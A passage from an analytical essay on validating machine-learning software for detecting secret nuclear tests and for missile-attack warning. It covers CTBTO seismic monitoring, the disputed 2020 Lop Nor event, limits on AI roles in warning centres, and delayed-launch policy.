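Seismologists also compare two magnitudes for the same event, one calculated from P waves, which pass through the body of the earth, and the other from waves that travel along its surface. An explosion is brief and compact and usually produces weaker surface waves than a shallow earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude. If both have a body-wave magnitude of 5, the earthquake might have a surface-wave magnitude of 5 and the explosion 4, which means the explosion's surface waves are a tenth the size. The surface waves of a small event disappear in the background noise, though, so the method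 fails for small explosions, which are the hardest to identify.

None of these methods can show that an explosion was nuclear, because rock responds in much the same way to a large chemical explosion.

### The network and its record

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. CTBTO (2026) counts 307 certified facilities of a planned 337. These facilities use seismometers, underwater microphones, and detectors of very low-pitched sound in the air and of radioactive material. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the organisation shares both raw and analysed data with its member states, so a government that doubts a result can repeat the analysis.

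States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. Many took place in the air or before today's seismic stations existed, so the records vary widely in quality. The labels can also be wrong. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) notes that seismologists have mistaken nuclear tests for earthquakes.

The best modern examples are the six tests that North Korea announced: one each in 2006, 2009 and 2013, two in 2016 and one in 2017. The CTBTO's automatic software detected all six. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Russell, 2017) shows that one station recorded waveforms with very similar shapes for five events at the North Korean site, which makes another test there easier to recognise.

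In a conference poster, Ali and Alamneh count 815,005 events from 2000 to 2024 in the CTBTO's expert-reviewed bulletin. The six North Korean tests make up about one event in 136,000. Detecting all six would, on its own, show with 95% confidence only that the software detects more than about 61% of such tests.

Evaluators can do much better by testing the parts of the claim separately. A seismometer registers a P wave of a given strength whether an earthquake or a bomb produced it, so evaluators can use hundreds of thousands of earthquakes to measure how weak a signal the network can detect. They can use quarry blasts and deliberate chemical explosions to test how well software distinguishes explosions from earthquakes. Determining whether the explosion was nuclear is a separate task, which is sometimes possible with the radioactivity detectors.

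### Software for finding real events

A program first has to decide which signals at different stations come from the same event. Arora and his co-authors report that as many as 90% of individual detections are false. The automatic software they set out to improve missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant magnitude range, and about half of the events it reported were spurious.

That older software, called Global Association, groups detections that could have a common source but ignores stations that detected nothing. NET-VISA, the machine-learning program that Arora and colleagues developed, uses Bayes' rule to find the set of events that best explains both the detections and their absence at other stations. Suppose a nearby station should detect a proposed event 95% of the time, but it detected nothing. If the event is real, the probability of that miss is 5%. If two such stations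 detected nothing and their misses are independent, the probability falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400, so the proposed event is probably a chance combination of unrelated signals.

The program also needs a prior for where events occur. It takes 99.9% of this from past earthquakes and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over the whole earth. An explosion in a place with no known earthquakes therefore starts with a low but nonzero probability, which strong signals can easily outweigh.

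Arora and colleagues estimated NET-VISA's settings from two and a half months of data and tested it on seven other days. They treated the analysts' list of 832 events as correct. Global Association found 69.7% of these events and missed about 252, while NET-VISA found 88.5% and missed about 96, without reporting more false events.

Analysts have used NET-VISA alongside the older software, Global Association, since 2018. Between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA found 86% of the events in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 70% for Global Association. The rules for matching events differed slightly from those in the original one-week test, but NET-VISA's advantage persisted through a year of real use. Analysts still had to remove many false events, which made up 53% of NET-VISA's list and 56% of Global Association's.

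The analysts' list also misses real events. A more detailed American catalogue contained 132 events in the continental United States during the test period. The analysts' list included 3% of them, while NET-VISA found 14%. Some events counted as NET-VISA's mistakes are therefore probably real, and evaluators can tell this because they have an independent catalogue.

*Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large test. It used 587,407 events from the CTBTO's first automatic list, from October 2013 to November 2023. Experts had confirmed about 42% of them. The researchers held back the last year's 61,658 events for testing, set each model to keep 95% of the real events, and measured how many false ones it rejected.

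| Model | False events rejected |
|---|---|
| Simple model using depth, magnitude and numbers of stations | 30% |
| The same, with scores for how well the signals and silences fit the physics | 59% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) using which stations detected the event | 64% |
| Random forest with all of this information | 72% |

Adding physical knowledge helped both kinds of model. But if the test year had the usual share of real events, a model that kept 95% of them would still discard nearly 1,300. That would be too many for an automatic filter in a system meant to detect a single small test. Cohen and colleagues propose the simpler model as a screening aid for analysts.

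The final classifier also leaves out location, although including it would probably have improved the scores. If the classifier used location, a government that knew which regions' events it tended to dismiss could choose one of those regions for a secret test.

The correct answers in these evaluations record only whether an event was real. No country announced a nuclear test in the year that Cohen and colleagues used for evaluation, so their error rates don't show how well a model distinguishes nuclear tests from earthquakes.

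### Software for telling blasts from earthquakes

Other researchers train classifiers to identify the cause of an event. In the Ostrava region of the Czech Republic, quarry blasts, natural earthquakes and tremors caused by mining occur within a small area. *Machine learning approaches to seismic event classification in the Ostrava region* (2025) uses about 40,000 labelled records of the three types. Because the same stations recorded all three, a classifier can't learn that one station mostly records blasts and another mostly earthquakes. But quarries blast repeatedly in the same place, so a strict evaluator would hold back whole quarries for testing instead of random blasts.

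Researchers can also check what a model has learned. In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025), deep neural networks classified events in the Pacific Northwest better than older methods. For earthquakes, the models relied on energy at 5 to 15 vibrations per second around the arrival of the S waves. For explosions, they relied on slower vibrations around the start of the P waves and a long tail afterwards. The link between S waves and earthquakes fits the physics. The long tail might be typical of local blasts near the surface, so it would be risky to expect it from a nuclear test deep underground.

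The hardest test for such a classifier is to train it in one region and use it in another. Rock, stations and blasting methods all change, so accuracy in the training region can overstate accuracy elsewhere. The researchers in the Pacific Northwest found that adding data from outside their original set helped their models generalize. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (2022) instead adds physical measurements, such as the P/S ratio, to a deep network. This should help in unfamiliar regions, since explosions push rock outwards everywhere. Evaluators can test whether it does, because there are blasts and earthquakes on every inhabited continent.

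Most "explosions" in these collections are chemical, and quarries usually fire many small charges one after another. A high score for recognising quarry blasts is therefore only indirect evidence about nuclear tests, which are single, much larger explosions. American researchers try to get more direct evidence from controlled explosions. *Seismic DAS observations of a large underground chemical explosion in dry tuff* (2025) describes one in Nevada on October 18, 2023, equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, with a magnitude of 1.7. Because the researchers knew the size, place and time beforehand, they could check any software's estimates against them.

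Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Desert shake up* describes a further project, which compares chemical explosions with natural earthquakes at Rock Valley in Nevada. The earthquakes there occurred only about two kilometres down and have signatures similar to those of explosions. If the explosions take place in the same rock, differences in the records should come mainly from the source and not from the path the waves travel. That would make the comparison a very fair test of whether software can tell the two apart.

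### Small, muffled and hidden explosions

According to the CTBTO, the network can identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Records of smaller events are incomplete. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) estimates that the reviewed bulletin for a region around China's Lop Nor test site is complete only down to about magnitude 4. Events are about ten times as common at each magnitude as at the next one up, so the bulletin must be missing a great many small ones.

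One way to find seismic events is waveform cross-correlation, which searches for signals with the same shape as those from an earlier event nearby. In tests, it found enough new events to enlarge the reviewed bulletin by 50% to 70%. It doesn't work without an earlier event close to the new one, and it works badly when the background noise resembles the signal, as it does after a large earthquake.

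Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025), at Los Alamos, measured how much earthquakes hide explosions by inserting the recorded signal of an explosion in Nevada into ordinary background noise and into earthquake records. Their detector found a buried explosion of 1.7 tons 97% of the time in ordinary noise but only 37% of the time during an earthquake. The earthquake happened within 100 seconds of the explosion and about 250 kilometres away (Seismological Society of America, *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?*, 2025). A government could keep a device ready and wait for an earthquake, or preferably a swarm, which Los Alamos National Laboratory says can reduce detection further.

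This experiment also simulates a rare event, but it combines two real recordings, unlike the simulated attacks used for warning software. The main assumption is that the two signals simply add, which is reasonable for weak waves far from their source.

A government could also weaken a test's seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which seismologists call decoupling. Kitov estimates that a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres could hide an explosion of around 1,000 tonnes. Chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities produced signals five to ten times weaker than usual. If the signal grows in proportion to the size of the explosion, a test of 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes in such a tunnel would look like one of 500 tonnes. The Soviet Union carried out a decoupled nuclear test at Azgir that stations outside the country did not detect. But hot gas from a test may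 escape through cracks and reveal it, unless thick layers of salt seal the cavity.

On September 30, 2026, the United States set off another underground chemical explosion. The Energy Department said it aimed to get better at detecting small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the explosion as imitating the kind of muffled nuclear test that American officials accuse China of conducting.

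### The disputed event of June 2020

In February 2026, the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon at Lop Nor on June 22, 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, based the accusation on a signal of magnitude 2.75 at a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres away. He said the signal was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake", ruled out mining blasts and claimed that China had muffled the explosion. China's embassy called the allegation "entirely unfounded". JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) quotes China as also accusing the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

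The CTBTO had first said it had found no event that day consistent with a nuclear explosion. On February 17 it added that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 a.m. Greenwich time. They were far below the level of 500 tonnes, and the organisation said it could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone. The two statements are compatible because the network cannot identify tests this small.

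Yeaw spoke of a single explosion, but the coordinates that the CTBTO published for its two events are about 60 kilometres apart. Location estimates for such weak events can be far off, so the distance doesn't prove that he was wrong.

Kitov used waveform cross-correlation to search the data for June 21 to 23 again. He found 30 small events in the region, including 12 on June 22, but did not identify any as a test. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested to him that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. The disputed signal also falls within those hours, but this is only weak evidence for a mining blast, because a government might also prefer to test a weapon in the daytime.

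CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the allegation. CSIS also noticed a magnitude 4.1 event later that day, about 200 kilometres from the site. The US Geological Survey put its depth at 10 kilometres, while the CTBTO's bulletin lists what appears to be the same event, with a matching time, at a depth of zero. Depth was therefore a poor clue even for an event more than ten times as strong as the disputed signal.

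The treaty includes ways to investigate disputed events, such as on-site inspections, but nobody can use them until nine more countries ratify it. For now, the cause is unknown. The CTBTO could say so because it knows the limit of its network. A warning display that shows a score for every track would need a similar limit, below which it shows no score.

### Why rarity is not the main obstacle

| | Secret nuclear test | Nuclear missile attack |
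|---|---|---|
| Real cases | More than 2,000 tests, though not all well recorded | None |
| Known right answers | Announced tests, known blasts and reviewed earthquakes | Launches, missile types and landing areas, but not attacks |
| Controlled trials | Chemical explosions of known size, place and time | Test flights and drills |
| Confirmation that it is nuclear | Radioactive material, if any escapes | A nuclear explosion |
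| Time to decide | Hours or days, and often much longer | Minutes |

Rarity alone doesn't prevent validation. Nuclear tests are about one in 136,000 events in the reviewed bulletin, which is similar to the earlier example's assumption of an attack on one day in 100,000. Detection of tests can be validated, unlike detection of attacks, because some tests have happened and other events can stand in for them.

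A chemical explosion is a good stand-in for a nuclear test because the seismic waves depend on how the explosion pushes the rock, not on why someone set it off. Seismologists can also compare it with records of real nuclear tests to find out how the two differ. A country could likewise fire a salvo of its own unarmed missiles to test whether its software counts them correctly, but it would have no real attack to compare the salvo with.

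Seismic monitoring benefits from having time as much as from having data. The CTBTO's software produces its first list of events about an hour after the signals arrive and its third after about six hours, and analysts then review the events by hand. They can cope with a first list that is more than half false because nobody has to act on it. Certain radioactive substances in later air samples can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. The allegation about June 2020 became public more than five years after the event, and if it is wrong, the harm will be mostly diplomatic. An officer who has a few minutes to assess a missile warning can't wait for analysts to review the data or for air samples.

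Success with nuclear tests is therefore good evidence that machine learning can help to detect rare physical events. The closest equivalent in attack warning is detecting a launch, which evaluators can already test. A seismic classifier doesn't have to recognise an attack, and even one that never missed a nuclear explosion couldn't do so, because it couldn't determine who had set off the bomb or why.

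A seismic system would also report a nuclear explosion too late for launch on warning. Seismic data might be more useful to a state that waits for explosions before it retaliates, as the Soviet Perimeter system was meant to do. The software would still need different tests, because its error rates on underground explosions would not show how well it detects warheads exploding above a city. A bomb that explodes in the air passes much less of its energy into the ground than one buried in rock.

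## Deciding what the system may be allowed to do

Software that nobody can test on a nuclear attack may still be good enough for some jobs in a warning centre. The evaluator has to recommend which ones, and supporters of machine learning have good reasons to want it used for many of them.

### The supporters' case

Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop (2025) broadly agreed that AI was still immature but already part of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, says AI will be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and would exclude it only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. Many scholars who consider AI in nuclear command destabilising also accept that it could improve warning, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial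 Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

Supporters' first argument is about workload. American crews see about 1,200 false tracks for every real event, and people who search for something that rare often overlook it. Software can compare every track with every other source of data without getting tired.

A program that constantly compared the warning displays with data taken directly from the sensors might have caught some past false alarms sooner. In November 1979 and June 1980, the displays showed missiles that the satellites had not detected. The program could have flagged both contradictions within seconds, while the officers needed minutes. Messmer thinks that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

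Supporters can add that a new tool need only improve on present practice. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the Joint Staff, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that American warning is already highly automated, so the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of the existing system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a "trust gap", a period when a technology works better than its users believe. Militaries that refuse a better tool during that period might miss false warnings it could have caught.

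This case is convincing for tools that check equipment and sort tracks, but weaker for software that judges whether an attack is under way. Long gives no measurements, and an evaluator could make only half of his comparison, because live data can show which system raises more false alarms but not which would miss more attacks. The checks that would have caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 are also simple enough for an engineer to write by hand. Saving time helps only if people use it to check the warning. A panellist at the event where Long's paper circulated argued that slowness can calm a crisis by leaving room for diplomacy.

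### Ranking the roles

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes do little harm.
- Companies already use AI for something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- There is a clear right answer to compare it with.
- The rest of the system can work without it.
- Independent safeguards can limit the damage if it fails.

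The more of these criteria a use meets, the more sense it makes, but he doesn't add them into a score because they measure different things. The table applies this approach to six possible roles, from least to most consequential.

| Role | Evidence that could support it | What would stay untested | Harm if it errs | Reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting faulty sensors | Maintenance records, deliberately broken equipment | Jamming and damage in an attack | Crews ignore a working sensor or trust a broken one | Flag faults, but leave disconnection to people |
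| Removing false tracks | Thousands of real tracks a month | Tracks from a nuclear attack | A real missile disappears from view | Sort tracks, never delete them |
| Classifying launches | Test flights, space launches, wars | New missiles, mass launches | A space launch looks like a missile, or the reverse | Only types on a tested list |
| Advising that an alarm is false | Past false alarms, staged faults | How often it would dismiss a real attack | Leaders disbelieve a real warning | Only for states whose weapons would survive |
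| Producing a fused attack verdict | Tests of its parts | Whether it recognises an attack | A mistaken launch, or no response to an attack | Never as confirmation of an attack |
| Triggering a response | Drills and simulations | The verdict behind it and the enemy's reaction | Nuclear war, if the response is a launch | Waking people, never launching |

Spotting faulty sensors meets nearly all of Lin's conditions, and he gives predictive maintenance, a similar task, as an example of low stakes. The system's role still needs a limit, because jamming at the start of an attack might look like a fault, and a crew that believed its radar was broken might stop watching it.

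For false tracks, the risk depends mostly on whether people can still see what the software rejects.

A tool can also drift from one role into another. Suppose a filter scores each track only to order the operator's queue. In a crisis, an officer might cite a score of 0.97 to claim that an attack is almost certainly real. The Federation of American Scientists calls this "function creep" and proposes requiring a new review, new tests and new authorisation for any move to a riskier role.

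A fused verdict can nearly trigger a response even if a person makes the final decision. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with sensor data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader is technically a human in the loop but has no other information on which to base a decision. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a government could build Lin's chain without breaking that commitment.

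*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) suggests keeping the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million per year, instead of ruling on particular roles. American regulators set a similar numerical goal for nuclear reactors, of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of operation. To check a design, analysts would multiply the frequency of each possible error by the chance that every later safeguard fails.

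Suppose the software falsely reports an attack once every 1,000 days, or 0.365 times a year. To stay within Saltini and Pan's limit on accidental launches, the later safeguards must not all fail together more than once in about 3.7 million false reports. Engineers can use this calculation to decide which safeguard to improve, but nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that countries may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. Their limit also covers only accidental launches, so a system that never reported an attack would meet it.

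### A false-alarm adviser

Sankaran expects AI to improve the speed and quality of existing warning only incrementally. He thinks leaders need more help with their fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake, so he proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alarm is false.

His models are people who showed restraint, including Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general. During a NATO exercise in 1983, Perroots recommended against raising American readiness, even though parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. A presidential advisory board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

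All warnings of nuclear missile attack so far have been false, so an algorithm trained only on them could get a perfect score by always answering "false alarm". A better algorithm would look for specific innocent causes. For example, it might report that the sun, a cloud and the satellite are in the right positions for a reflection, or that a track matches an announced rocket launch. Operators could check these reports, and evaluators could test the algorithm on old alarms and staged faults.

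The evaluator would still lack the most important number. Suppose the adviser finds an innocent cause for 90% of false alarms, but also wrongly finds one for 5% of real attacks. In the earlier example of a crisis, the odds of an attack after an alarm were 10 to 1. If the adviser then reports an innocent cause, the odds fall to

10 × 0.05 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56 to 1,

which is still a 36% chance of attack. If the adviser wrongly dismissed only 1% of real attacks, the chance would be 10%, and if it dismissed half of them, 85%. Only real attacks could show which figure is right.

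The adviser would also influence leaders when it found no innocent cause for an alarm. With the same error rates, that result multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95 ÷ 0.1, or 9.5. In the crisis, that raises the chance of attack from 91% to 99%. An adviser designed only to encourage restraint can therefore make a launch more likely. This is most dangerous when a false alarm has a new cause. If half of all false alarms have causes that the adviser can't recognise, it would find an innocent cause for only 45% of them. Failing to find one should then multiply the odds by only about 1.7.

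Wrongly dismissing a real attack would do much less harm to a state with a secure second-strike force. The United States might lose its silo-based missiles and many of its leaders, but its submarines at sea could still retaliate after the first explosions. A state that kept all its weapons at a few known bases might lose its only chance to respond. Its enemy would also have more reason to disguise an attack as a false alarm, and public accounts of past false alarms would help the enemy choose how.

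The advisory system is therefore least risky for a government that could also safely ignore its sensors and wait. It might still help that government by giving a frightened president a specific reason to wait.

### Safeguards and silent running

Before crews rely on a new tool, an evaluator can require it to run silently, processing live data for months while the crews use the existing system and can't see the new output. The US Air Force did something similar with new ground software for its SBIRS warning satellites in 2016. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, the test ran from June 12 to August 30, in parallel with the old ground system. It used real events, simulated sensor data and playbacks of recorded events. (It wasn't silent, because it coincided with a trial period of operational use.)

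Such trials can affect decisions. After a 2012 test of earlier SBIRS equipment, the Air Force used a DOT&E report in deciding to hold another trial before accepting the system.

Six months of silent running at the Space Force's 2023 rates would include about 39,000 potential missile events, about 33 of them real. The figures in the table are for software that misses no launch and raises no false alarm of attack.

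| Question | What six months could show, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| How many false tracks does it reject? | A precise figure for that half of the year |
| How many launches does it miss? | Fewer than about 9% |
| How often does it falsely report an attack? | No more than about once every two months |
| How many nuclear attacks would it miss? | Nothing |
| How would crews respond to it? | Nothing, because they can't see its output |

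The season of a trial also matters, because one that ended on August 30 would have missed late September, when sunlight on high clouds caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Testers can add simulated use. An officer quoted in SpaceNews said his team had compressed nearly ten years of it into two months for an SBIRS satellite. But those simulated years include only the conditions that someone put into the simulation.

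Another safeguard is to let the software return "unknown" when a record is unlike its training data or falls between two classes. An evaluator can test this by leaving a missile type out of training and checking whether the software returns "unknown" for it. If the software returned "unknown" for 1% of events, crews would have about two a day to examine, which seems manageable. In a nuclear attack, it might return hundreds within minutes. The written procedure must therefore state what "unknown" means. If officers treated it as a sign of attack, every new kind of rocket could set off an alarm.

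The evaluator should also require the system to make the raw data available to the crew during an alarm and to store them so that engineers can replay the event later with different software. The display should show the result from each type of sensor next to any fused result. Horowitz suggests that slight doubt about an effective algorithm could protect against automation bias in detecting missile attacks.

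Finally, the military should decide in advance when to withdraw the software. Suppose trials supported the claim that it misses no more than 2% of launches. If it then missed four of the next 50, the claim would be hard to believe, because a system with a 2% miss rate would have less than a 2% chance of missing four or more. A new sensor, a retrained model or a successful red-team attack could also be reasons to withdraw it. Withdrawal is realistic only if the tool is separable in Lin's sense, so crews need to practise without it and engineers need to keep the older system working. The rule should also cover crises, when the data are most likely to differ from the training data but the crew is least able to cope with a sudden change of equipment.

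### Making a fast verdict unnecessary

These safeguards would matter less if leaders did not need an answer within minutes. Falcone and colleagues recommend a delayed strike, called "decide under attack", to remove that need, partly because of the weaknesses of machine learning. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes a delay of a few hours, after which submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving silo-based missiles would carry out the strike unless the president had cancelled it.

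With the delay, the software would only have to be good enough to justify waking people and preparing forces. A false report of intercontinental missiles would become obvious within about half an hour, when no warheads exploded, and the president could still cancel the strike.

Winnefeld acknowledges that one danger would remain. After a false warning and a launch order, the president might die or the command network might fail before anyone cancelled the strike. He considers this combination extremely unlikely, which is reasonable unless the same enemy causes both the false warning and the loss of communications.

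Critics of delay worry more about deterrence. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* argues that the possibility of a prompt launch creates the uncertainty needed to deter a first strike, and that this would matter more if Russia fielded many more warheads than the United States. Military planners have long favoured quick launch. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history published by the National Security Archive (2019) suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to a possible Soviet submarine attack on American silos.

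Winnefeld's proposal partly answers this objection, because a president who was certain of an attack could still launch immediately. But Falcone and colleagues argue that having that option puts pressure on a president to use it. A government that keeps prompt launch for deterrence therefore keeps some of the pressure that the delay is meant to remove.

Others think the present danger is exaggerated. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports the view that prompt launch options are not inherently destabilising, since the president can already delay a response. The National Interest's *Deterrence Assurance* adds that the United States would not launch ballistic missiles without at least dual confirmation of an attack. But War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* points out that even several sensors together can't determine whether the incoming warheads are armed.

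Being allowed to wait may not be enough, either. In *The Author Responds*, von Hippel (2024) warns that Strategic Command would press the president to launch if it were convinced the attack was real. Winnefeld, who once commanded NORAD, observed many exercises and concluded that a president would very likely be uncertain during those minutes. If leaders had planned and practised a delayed strike, an uncertain president could order that instead of an immediate launch.

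This remedy works only for states whose weapons would survive for those few hours. If an attack could destroy all of a country's missiles within ten minutes, its leader might have none left to fire three hours later.
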